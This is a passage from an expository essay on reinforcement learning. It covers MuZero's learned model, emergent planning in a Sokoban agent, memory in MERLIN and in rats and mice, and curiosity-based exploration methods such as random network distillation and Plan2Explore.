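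- the rewards that followed
- the returns that followed, estimated partly by search
- the moves that its search preferred

These targets include no observations, but they were enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* also reports a stricter test of MuZero's model in Go. When the programs searched for up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. A seriously wrong model would have led the longer searches to bad moves.

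Christopher Grimm and colleagues' theory of value equivalence describes what such a model has to get right. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for each combination, it correctly predicts the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose the food is always in B. A model that merges boxes A, C and D into a single "no food" outcome still predicts the return correctly, whatever the rat does. If the food can move to C, a second value function gives C and D different values, and the merged model fails.

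*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the class of acceptable models shrinks as we add policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. This matches what Richens and colleagues found about goals. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's training objective in these terms.

MuZero's model should therefore be accurate about the play it was trained on and unreliable elsewhere. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, using 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The model became less accurate as the policy being evaluated moved away from MuZero's own, which limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does. MuZero's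 search reduces this problem by favouring moves that its policy network already rates highly, because the model is more accurate about those moves.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder that reconstructs the observation from MuZero's internal state. In 9×9 Go, the decoder placed the stones correctly for familiar positions. It left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. When the model predicted further ahead than the five steps used in training, its predictions stayed close to actual play in the board games but drifted from it in the Atari games.

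The decoder's errors also trained the rest of the network, so this test doesn't isolate what reward teaches. Decoders also tend to neglect small objects, so the agent may have tracked the ball even when it was missing from the decoded image. Still, adding the decoder had little overall effect on play, so MuZero apparently didn't need to learn to reconstruct the screen in order to play. In Breakout, it scored 359 with the decoder and 383 without it.

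### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that, unlike MuZero, has no component designed to be a model. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent runs a three-layer recurrent network three times before each move. It learned by a model-free method from 250 million moves.

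Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's activity at each square. One kind of probe predicted the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed the solution itself. The probes did far better than similar ones trained directly on the puzzle.

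Together, the answers form a route for each box, and Bush and colleagues could watch the routes develop. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the routes became more accurate predictions of what it did next.

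A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the routes represented in the network changed the agent's behaviour. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, then altered the network's activity to mean "never" along the short route and to point towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size in random directions.

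| Layer changed | Player's route | Random change | Box's route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is evidence that the agent represents the future consequences of its actions and uses them to choose what to do, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues can't provide. The agent had only one kind of goal, but every puzzle was different, so no fixed sequence of moves would have worked. Varied situations can apparently force an agent to look ahead, much as varied goals do.

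The agent's knowledge was also narrower than a world model. The probes picked up what the agent was going to do and where the boxes would go as a result, not what would happen after each move it could make. The network was well suited to the task, because its memory is a grid that lines up with the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

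### A learning rule that invented its own predictions

MuZero's designers chose to have the agent predict rewards, values and moves. In a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, an automated search made this choice instead (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). The agents produce a policy and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A separate "meta-network" takes in the agent's outputs and rewards, and supplies the loss that trains both the policy and the extra outputs. The meta-network starts out random, so the loss it supplies is useless at first. The researchers ran a large population of agents, measured how well each performed, and adjusted the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance.

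Researchers discovered one learning rule using 57 Atari games and tested it on two families of environments that were not part of the search. They then added those families to the search and tested the resulting rule on three more games, including Sokoban. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and searching across more environments produced better rules.

The extra outputs had come to predict large rewards in the near future and how uncertain the agent's policy would soon be. The earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had already found an alternative to value functions in this way. The search started with no notion of value and ended up with something similar, which suggests that predicting future reward is a natural part of learning from reward. But the researchers provided outputs that could become predictions, and those outputs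 forecast rewards and the agent's own behaviour. The result does not suggest that a search for better reward learning would lead to predicting whole observations.

### Prediction as a training signal and as knowledge

Asking whether an agent needs prediction can mean asking whether it has to end up able to predict or whether its training has to include prediction as a target. The Sokoban player had no training target for future positions, but it learned to foresee where its boxes would go. Richens and colleagues show that a sufficiently general agent has to know much more than that. They argue that this removes a main reason for model-free training, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model.

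Observations can also teach such facts faster than reward does. The outcomes of 25 turns on the slippery floor carry 25 bits if P is 0.5, while a reward for reaching the left arm at most 12 times carries 1 bit. A robot that will have to pursue many goals therefore has a lot to gain from training on prediction, though one that will only fetch food from B may need only a model as narrow as MuZero's.

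## Memory of events that were never rewarded

A robot that may get a new goal has to remember things that bring it no reward under its current goal. Suppose a lamp at the entrance to a maze shows red or green at step 1. The robot then walks down a long, bare corridor and reaches a junction at step 100, where it should turn left if the lamp was red and right if it was green. Nothing at step 1 indicates that the colour is worth storing, and by step 100 the robot can no longer see the lamp.

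A small calculation shows why reward is a weak guide here. Let c be −1 for red and +1 for green. The robot stores w × c, where the weight w controls how strongly it writes the colour to memory. A second weight, v, controls how strongly the stored value affects its turn, so that it turns the correct way with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−vw))

The slope of p with respect to w is v × p(1 − p). If the robot hasn't yet learned to use its memory, v is zero, so the slope is zero and reward can't improve what the robot stores. If w is zero, the memory is empty, so the robot can't learn to use it either. With both weights at 0.1, the slope is about 0.025. If the stored value also fades by 5% at every step, only 0.6% of it remains after 99 steps, and the slope falls to about 0.00016. The robot has to detect this effect from a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each episode.

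Engineers often further limit how far back a reward can affect learning. To save computation, they calculate gradients only over a window of recent steps, a method called truncated backpropagation. With a window of 20 steps, the reward at step 100 can't change how the robot processes the lamp at step 1.

Self-supervised prediction provides a target at every step. If the robot's network has to reconstruct each image from its internal code, leaving out the lamp causes an error at step 1, whatever happens later at the junction. A very small lamp might still be left out, since reconstruction tends to neglect small details. Even if the network encodes the lamp's colour at step 1, it may lose that information by step 100. The corridor looks the same after a red lamp as after a green one, so the network can predict every corridor frame perfectly without storing the colour.

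### Rats that learned before there was food

Animals can learn things before they have a use for them. In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 on (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*).

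The errors of the regularly fed rats fell steadily over the 17 days, while those of the unfed rats fell only a little. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reports that the third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, one day after food first appeared. These rats then did even better than the regularly fed ones. They had apparently learned a good deal about the maze in the first ten days without showing it. Psychologists use the term latent learning for learning that happens without reward and shows only when a later goal makes it useful.

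A purely model-free learner would struggle to improve so quickly. In simple TD learning, value moves back by one junction per run, so the food would take about 14 runs to affect the first turn. A policy-gradient method would credit the whole run at once but strengthen the wrong turns along with the right ones.

Another possible explanation is that getting out of the maze was a mild reward, since the unfed rats also improved somewhat. Jonson (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested a theory that rats tire of blind alleys and avoid them, and also spend more time on the true path than on any other. They could pick up good habits this way without knowing where any turn leads.

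Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran an experiment at the University of Iowa that is hard to explain in either of these ways. Their Y-shaped maze had food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats ate and drank their fill beforehand, then made four runs a day for a week, two to each side. After every run they went back to a cage with other rats, so both arms led to the same mild reward. The researchers then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, more of the hungry rats went left than right, and more of the thirsty rats went right than left. The rats had practised equally with both arms, so they must have learned what each one contained.

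Tolman concluded more broadly that rats build maps of their surroundings. In another of his experiments, which Ormrod also describes, researchers blocked a familiar route to food and offered the rats 18 other alleys. The rats most often chose one that led roughly straight to the food. However, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, finds that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking shortcuts. The evidence for latent learning doesn't depend on this result, because a rat can know which turns are dead ends without knowing which direction the food is in.

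### Mice that ran without water

In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (*Nature*, 2025), Zhong, Baptista and colleagues looked for the effects of unrewarded experience in the brain. Mice ran on a ball with their heads fixed while screens showed them two virtual corridors, for example one with leaves on its walls and one with circles. One group was thirsty and got water in one of the corridors. A second group, which was not thirsty, ran through the same corridors without getting water. A third saw only striped walls, to control for the effects of running in virtual reality.

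The researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once in the visual parts of the cortex. For each neuron they calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ½(σ₁ + σ₂)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average responses in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron with an average response of 5 in the leaf corridor and 4 in the circle corridor, and a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues called a neuron selective if its d′ was 0.3 or higher, or −0.3 or lower.

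In one set of visual areas, towards the midline of the brain, many more neurons became selective in the mice that got water. Much the same happened in the mice that got none, but not in those that saw stripes. The unrewarded mice also developed distinct responses to two different leaf corridors, although they had never been rewarded in either. Reward therefore can't have been necessary for most of the change. It did seem to matter in areas further forward, where only the rewarded mice developed neurons that became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water came.

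Zhong and colleagues then tested whether unrewarded experience helps with later learning. Eleven new mice ran through textured corridors for ten days without water, seven ran through striped ones, and five had no such pretraining. All of them spent the next five days learning which of two textured corridors gave water. On the first day that they had to lick to get the water, the mice pretrained in textured corridors could tell the two corridors apart and the others couldn't. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the early experience sped up learning but gave no lasting advantage.

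The groups were small, with only four rewarded mice in the main comparison of neurons. Running may also have been rewarding, but presumably equally so in both corridors, in which case it couldn't have taught the mice to distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues leave open which learning rule the brain used, and it may not have involved forecasting anything. The mice also learned slowly, over days, to tell textures apart, which is more like training the visual part of a network than remembering the colour of one lamp.

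### How MERLIN decides what to store

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, built an agent at DeepMind to remember single events. The agent, called MERLIN, consists of a predictor, a policy and a memory, which is a table with one row per step. Each step goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads from the memory and forecasts a code for the next observation.
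2. The observation arrives, and the predictor uses it to correct the forecast. The corrected code, z, reduces about 10,000 numbers to one or two hundred.
3. The policy receives z, looks up rows of the memory that resemble a search key it has produced, and chooses an action.
4. The program writes z into a new row.
5. Decoders try to reconstruct the observation from z, and another network uses z to predict the return. Their errors train the predictor.

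MERLIN writes to memory at every step, so it doesn't have to learn when to write. In most tasks it also adds to each memory row a weighted sum of the codes that came afterwards, so the memory of a doorway includes some record of what lay beyond it. This helped in a task where the agent had to find out which objects were good to eat. A simple classifier could tell good objects from bad ones with 63% accuracy using the code stored shortly before the agent first ate an object, and with 93% accuracy using the part added later.

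Reward trains the policy, including what it looks up in memory, but Wayne and colleagues block the policy's gradient from reaching the predictor. The choice at step 100 therefore can't directly change how MERLIN encodes the lamp at step 1. Removing the block made no obvious difference to performance, so that gradient was apparently unnecessary for the memory. Reward still affects what goes into the memory, because z must also help predict the return.

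Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with two agents that learned what to store from reward. RL-LSTM's only memory is the state of a recurrent network. RL-MEM also has a memory table like MERLIN's, but it learns what to write there from the success of its actions. In four navigation tasks, the agents had 90 seconds to find a goal in an unfamiliar set of rooms as often as they could, restarting from a random place after each visit. The table gives the average number of visits, along with scores from two professional game testers.

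| Task | MERLIN | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rooms | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline to navigate by | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Larger area | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

In the larger area, only MERLIN got faster at returning to the goal after finding it once. The other agents probably relied more on efficient searching than on memory to reach it.

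Another task was modelled on latent learning in rats. The agent collected apples in a T-shaped maze that had a different object in each side room, and the objects were worth nothing at the time. It then collected more apples in a long corridor elsewhere. Finally it returned to the maze, where the doors to the side rooms were closed and a glass case displayed one of the objects. The agent could open only one door. It earned 10 points if that door led to the matching object and lost 3 if it didn't. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while the other two agents did no better than chance.

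This is a weaker kind of latent learning than Tolman's rats showed, because MERLIN played the game many times and the rats had no such series of practice mazes. Each game ended with a choice that earned MERLIN a reward for having remembered the objects. The particular objects were new and brought no reward when MERLIN saw them, but training had given its policy many chances to learn to look up objects of this kind.

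Wayne and colleagues also found that MERLIN did worse when they removed either the targets for reconstructing observations or the target for predicting the return. They then varied the weight of return prediction. When it was very low, the codes left out what was rewarding, and when it was very high, they left out most of what the agent saw. The version that predicted images most clearly did not perform best.

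### When reward is enough to train a memory

Agents trained only on reward can learn to remember if the task is easier. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs in an endless series of corridors. A cue at the start of each corridor indicates whether to turn left or right at the end, and replaces the previous cue. A correct turn earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Recurrent agents, including PPO-LSTM (a recurrent network trained by a common policy-gradient method), were best at replacing old cues. Agents with specially structured memories succeeded only under narrow conditions, and agents that used transformers, the type of network behind language models, often failed at anything harder than retaining a single cue.

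An LSTM, the recurrent network in question, controls its memory with gates. In simplified form, each memory cell s changes by the rule

sₜ = fₜ × sₜ₋₁ + iₜ × (new input)

where f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. If f stays at 0.999 along a corridor, 91% of the cue remains after 99 steps. When a new cue arrives, the network can set f close to 0 and i close to 1, which replaces the old cue with the new one. A table like MERLIN's keeps both cues, so the policy has to work out which is the more recent.

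The corridors also suit learning from reward. The agent receives the cue as part of a short list of numbers, so it doesn't have to learn to pick out a lamp in an image. Reward arrives at every junction, and the same kind of cue matters each time. Shchendrigin and colleagues also built a harder test, in which the agent has to fetch a cube of a given colour while other cubes jump to new places. In the hardest version, it sees where the cubes are but not their colours, so it must work out from memory which one has moved.

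The delay matters too. Wayne and colleagues lengthened the gradient window from 1.3 seconds of play to about 13 for the agents trained on reward. RL-MEM improved on a few tasks, but it needed much more training and never matched MERLIN. The longer window didn't help in a task with three water mazes, where an agent could spend a long time in the other two before returning to the first.

But a short window can't be the whole explanation. The agents also played a card game in which the player turns over one card at a time to find matching pairs. Although the window covered all 24 moves of the game, the agents trained on reward still couldn't learn it. They had to learn to recognise the pictures, store them and look them up all at once, and none of these skills brings much reward without the others. MERLIN learned to encode the pictures by reconstructing them, so its policy only had to learn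 from reward how to use the encodings.

### Knowledge that a network cannot use

MERLIN starts every episode with a blank memory, so anything it keeps from earlier episodes has to be in its weights. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that weights are a poor place to keep facts for an unforeseen purpose. For example, a language model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can later say whom Plato taught, but it often can't say who taught Aristotle unless the sentence is in its input. This failure is known as the reversal curse.

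Lampinen and colleagues reproduced this with small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, the training text contained 20,000 invented facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. Despite this practice at reversing facts, the network got almost none of the missing 200 reversals right. In another, the network learned codebooks that translate 40 symbols into other symbols. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but never in the examples of its use. The network could recite the definition, and it could use those entries when the definition was in its input, but it nearly always failed to use them when the definition was absent.

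These networks had learned entirely by predicting the next token, so prediction doesn't guarantee latent learning. The weights contained the information, but the network could retrieve it only when given prompts like those in its training. Facts that follow from general patterns are an exception. If nearly all the birds in the training text have wings, a network can infer that eagles do, even if that fact never appeared in the text.

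The same thing happened in mazes modelled on Tolman's. Each maze contained 20 objects, and training sent the agent to only 15 of them, although it often passed the other five on the way. One version of the agent learned from reward and also had to reconstruct everything it saw. Another learned by copying the best routes. Both were much worse at reaching the five objects that had never been goals.

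Lampinen and colleagues then gave the networks an episodic memory, a store of complete past experiences. Before each task, they added several stored episodes, at least one of them relevant, to the network's input. The networks did very well on the missing reversals and the unused codebook entries. The maze agents also improved significantly, though they still did far better with familiar goals. Retrieving only irrelevant episodes gave little benefit, so the networks must have been using the content of the relevant ones.

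Some evidence from animals supports this. Lampinen and colleagues note that damage to the hippocampus and the surrounding area, which are important for episodic memory, impairs some kinds of latent learning but not others.

Retrieval worked well only if the network had already learned to use information in its input. When the researchers removed the training texts that placed a fact and its reversal side by side, retrieval brought accuracy on the missing reversals to only about 12%. The researchers also chose the relevant episodes themselves, whereas an agent on its own would have to find them.

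### What prediction contributes to memory

MERLIN's designers provided its memory table and the rule that the agent writes to it at every step, but prediction determined much of what the stored codes kept. Reconstructing observations made the codes detailed enough for uses that nobody had yet rewarded, and predicting the return kept them from losing what mattered for reward. The table had 1,350 rows, enough for 90 seconds of the six-minute water-maze task. When it was full, the program followed a separate rule and overwrote the rows that the agent had read least.

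Prediction can also train a network to remember information that affects what comes next, which is probably how Bredis and colleagues' agent learned to keep track of objects. It wouldn't train the robot to remember the lamp's colour, because the colour doesn't affect what the robot sees in the corridor.

An agent could also put off the decision and keep everything. At 15 steps a second, a full day would fill about 1.3 million rows of MERLIN's memory, each holding 400 numbers, for a total of roughly 2 gigabytes. That is a practical amount to store, but the agent would then have to find the right row. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten abilities they want in an agent that learns throughout its life, including retrieving old information when it becomes relevant and learning things before any reward makes them useful.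 They know of no published test in which one agent showed all ten.

Keeping everything would at least make it easier to learn from reward. The robot wouldn't have to judge at step 1 whether the lamp matters. It could search its memory when it reaches the junction at step 100, and the reward for a good search would come just one turn later.

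## How agents respond to novelty

An agent can remember only what it has come across, so what it learns depends on where it goes. Suppose someone cuts a doorway in the corridor of the maze, with a staircase behind it. "Handling novelty" could mean that the robot detects the doorway, that it goes to look, or that it gets down the stairs without falling. These abilities can occur separately. A security camera that flags unusual images detects novelty but can't move to investigate it. A robot that takes occasional random turns will find new places without registering that they are new, and one that enters every new doorway may fall down the stairs.

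An agent can notice novelty almost entirely through prediction. If a robot predicts a bare wall and its camera shows a doorway, the prediction error marks the doorway as new. The error also provides a score for seeking novelty, but something has to turn that score into movement. To help the robot act well on the stairs, prediction can at best forecast the result of each step, using regularities learned elsewhere. The size of the error at the doorway doesn't indicate where the robot should put its foot.

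### Five ways to reward curiosity

Seeking usually works through an intrinsic reward, which the agent adds to the reward for its task:

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic

The number β sets how much novelty counts. When success at the task is too rare to learn from, the policy can learn from the intrinsic reward in the meantime.

**Prediction error.** Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward the agent for how wrong its forecast was:

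r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(sₜ₊₁) is a code for the next observation, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the agent's forecast of that code, and η sets the scale. If η is 1, the forecast is (1, 0), and the actual code is (0, 2), then the reward is ½ × (1 + 4) = 2.5. Like MuDreamer's network, the encoder learns to identify the action the agent has just taken, so the code can leave out details like leaves moving in a breeze.

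**Random network distillation.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use a network f whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the images x that the agent has seen:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The outputs mean nothing, but the copy matches them well for familiar images and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so this method can detect novelty without predicting what happens next.

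**Disagreement.** Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models to make the same forecast. The models start from different weights and learn from different samples of the agent's experience, and the reward is the variance of their forecasts:

r = (1/K) × Σₖ ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

K is the number of models, fₖ(x, a) is model k's forecast after action a, and f̄ is the average forecast. The models' forecasts are similar for places the agent knows well and differ elsewhere.

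**Learning progress.** Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the improvement in the forecast:

r = E[ε_old] − ε_new

The reward is the drop in ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error, after an update. If the update cuts the error from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, and if the error stays at 0.4, the reward is zero. A separate network estimates the old model's average error, because comparing with a single old forecast could give a negative reward even when the model had learned something.

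**Episodic novelty.** The agent compares each observation with a memory M of the current episode, which it empties before the next one. In a simple version, the reward is the distance d to the closest match:

r = min d(xₜ₊₁, m), over all m in M

A method called Never Give Up multiplies a reward for novelty within a single run by a measure of novelty over the agent's lifetime, which it computes with random network distillation. The agent is therefore rewarded for visiting many different places in every run, and rewarded more for visiting places it has rarely seen in its lifetime.

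### The noisy screen

Suppose a screen in the maze shows random dots, so that every pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability in each frame. A network that forecasts the value p has an average squared error of

½p² + ½(1 − p)²

Suppose a robot in a corridor can see a screen whose pixels are randomly 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network's best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Training can't reduce the error below this, while the error for the corridor walls falls towards zero. A robot rewarded for prediction error therefore earns the most by standing in front of the screen forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

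Prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, so an agent can reduce it by exploring. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much the agent explores.

Disagreement between models distinguishes random noise from novelty that an agent can learn to predict. If each pixel is random, a model's forecast after n frames is roughly the average of n coin tosses, so its variance is 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after 10 frames and 0.00025 after 1,000. The models come to agree on 0.5, although they remain equally wrong. The reward for learning progress also runs out. A new model that forecasts 0 everywhere has an average error of 0.5. Learning to forecast 0.5 instead yields a total reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, after which the reward stops.

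When a screen shows random images, episodic novelty fails if the agent compares raw pixels, because any two images differ in about half their pixels and every frame looks new. Random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the output of a fixed network, is partly vulnerable to this problem. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the copying task contains no randomness, but the screen keeps producing images the agent has never seen. Hou and colleagues say that this method needs a massive amount of data to filter out noise.

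In the 2017 experiments, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise that its actions could not affect. Their agent still reached its goal every time, while a version that forecast raw pixels did much worse. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) instead put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. A new picture is evidence that the agent changed the channel, so training a code to identify actions can lead it to keep some information about the picture. In a copy of this maze, disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better with it.

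Low disagreement among the models doesn't show that their predictions are right. Five copies of a weak network might all make the same blurred prediction of a swinging bunch of keys, and the agent would stop exploring the keys even though a better network could have learned to predict their motion.

### Does curiosity count as reward or as prediction?

In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues use one loss to train both a world model and a policy. The agent predicts encodings of its future observations, and a slowly updated copy of its own encoder supplies the targets. Training adjusts the world model to reduce the prediction loss. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the same loss as a reward, so the policy learns to seek situations where the loss is larger.

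One argument that agents need reward is that a forecast doesn't favour any action by itself. In active inference, an agent acts to keep its long-run surprise low, whereas a curious agent looks for surprise. Both could use the same forecasts, so the designer has to choose whether the agent uses them to seek surprise or to reduce it.

On the other hand, all the information in the curiosity reward comes from prediction. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity signal with random numbers, no agent found the goal. Even the reinforcement-learning algorithm is sometimes unnecessary. Disagreement between an agent's forecasts depends only on those forecasts, so the agent can calculate it before acting, along with how a slightly different action would change it. Pathak and colleagues later used this to train a policy directly, without estimating the gradient by trial and error. A simulated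 robot arm learned to touch objects roughly ten times faster than with REINFORCE. The method had only been shown to work over short horizons, and the policy was still trained to maximise a score.

Curiosity supports the view that an agent needs some score to choose by, but it counts against the view that an agent's abilities must come from the reward for its task. Meinert and colleagues call a learning signal reward-independent if it doesn't depend on the task reward that later makes the learning useful, even when the signal is itself implemented as a reward. This is a good convention because researchers can check it by withholding the task reward and seeing what the agent learns.

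### Agents trained on curiosity alone

In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error, without giving them the score, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can do well at some games just by trying to stay alive. Curious agents that used codes trained to identify actions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

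In Breakout, knocking out bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. Curiosity therefore rewards much the same behaviour as the score does. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games so that seeking novelty helps the player progress. But in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. An agent's score therefore depends on how well the game's design fits curiosity, as well as on how much the agent has learned.

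Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms on its first level, and the player has to collect keys to reach many of them. Agents trained only with random network distillation consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. They collected keys because keys led to new rooms. BYOL-Explore visited even more rooms without any reward from the game. With the game's reward added, a larger version beat the human reference score on all ten of the hardest-to-explore Atari games. Guo and colleagues also report that BYOL-Explore reached human-level performance on most of eight 3D tasks, where earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make significant progress.

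### Judging curiosity by the world model it builds

A game score is a poor measure of exploration if the purpose is to prepare for goals that haven't been set yet. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) measured what an agent could do after exploring in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Most curious agents learn that a place was surprising only after visiting it, when it is already less surprising. Their agent, Plan2Explore, simulates sequences in a Dreamer world model and heads for places where it expects the predictions of five models to differ.

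After the exploration phase, the researchers supplied a reward function, and the agent trained a new policy entirely in imagination. This is a zero-shot test, because the agent gets no practice at the task in the real environment. Across a range of simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore almost matched a Dreamer agent that had the task reward from the start. The researchers also trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. This agent learned little about other movements, and its experience was about as useful as data from random behaviour for learning to run backwards or to flip in either direction. Plan2Explore did well at all four tasks.

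*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 24 intrinsic rewards in one Dreamer framework. Nine were forms of curiosity, including all five described above. Four, called entropy objectives, rewarded the agent for visiting sparsely explored states. The other 11, called competency objectives, rewarded it for behaviour whose outcomes could be reliably told apart.

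Keller and colleagues blocked the gradients of both the task reward and the intrinsic reward from reaching the world model. Each intrinsic reward could therefore shape the model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. A separate network learned to predict the task reward from that experience, and its predictions trained the task policy in imagination. This made the task reward available for the zero-shot test without letting it influence where the agent went or what its world model represented.

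One set of 25 tasks involved controlling simulated bodies from readings such as joint positions. After a million steps of exploration, many of the agents matched one trained on the task reward. The other main test was Craftax, a survival game in which the agent sees images, gathers materials and makes tools. After five million steps, the best agent scored only 51% as much as one trained on reward, and many of the entropy and competency objectives did no better than random exploration.

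Curious agents also did about as well as reward-trained ones when they controlled a simulated walker from images, so images alone don't explain the gap. Keller and colleagues attribute it to the structure of Craftax, where many achievements build on earlier ones. An agent that never makes the basic tools gets no experience of what those tools allow.

The agents then practised Craftax with the task reward for 500,000 steps. Each kept its world model and stored experience but started with a new policy. The agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. However, the first agent had already spent five million steps exploring, so for a single task, exploring first takes more experience than it saves. If a second task benefited equally, exploring first would take slightly fewer steps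 in total, 6 million instead of 6.2 million.

Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because its memory of recent states complements the world model's memory. This explanation needs a separate test, because their exploration policy learned from imagined sequences of 15 steps, and the memory covered only the current sequence. Simpler rewards often did as well as elaborate ones. For example, plain prediction error did especially well in the zero-shot test in Craftax.

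More practice inside the world model could also harm later adaptation. Task policies received 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates in imagination before they began to practise for real. With the walker, more updates improved both initial performance and later adaptation. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved initial performance but made later adaptation worse. The policies with 500,000 updates started no better and adapted much worse, although these had been trained during exploration, while the model was still changing.

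Keller and colleagues think the model is accurate about familiar states but poor at predicting the transitions needed for further progress, so a policy that practises in it for too long becomes committed to what the model already covers. For example, a robot that practises too long in a model of the maze that lacks the new doorway might become so committed to its old route that it hardly ever tries the doorway.

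### Acting well in unfamiliar situations

A situation can be unfamiliar because the agent has a new goal in a place it knows, or because the place itself is new. Most of the evidence that reward-free knowledge transfers concerns new goals. Meinert and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, in environments with a finite number of states and episodes of limited length, an agent can collect enough data without reward to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward specified later. But the agent must have explored everywhere that matters, so the theorem does not cover unfamiliar places, such as a staircase a robot has never seen.

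An agent that explores imperfectly can fail at new goals even in a familiar place. Keller and colleagues also tested their agents in a simulated kitchen. Random network distillation produced an agent that could open the microwave every time. None of the 24 intrinsic rewards produced an agent that could open the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, with a success rate of 20%.

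For new places, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using curiosity alone, then moved it to later levels. The table gives the average distance it covered:

| Training, all on curiosity | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466.0 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
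| New level only, 3.5 million (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) | 455.5 | 42.2 |

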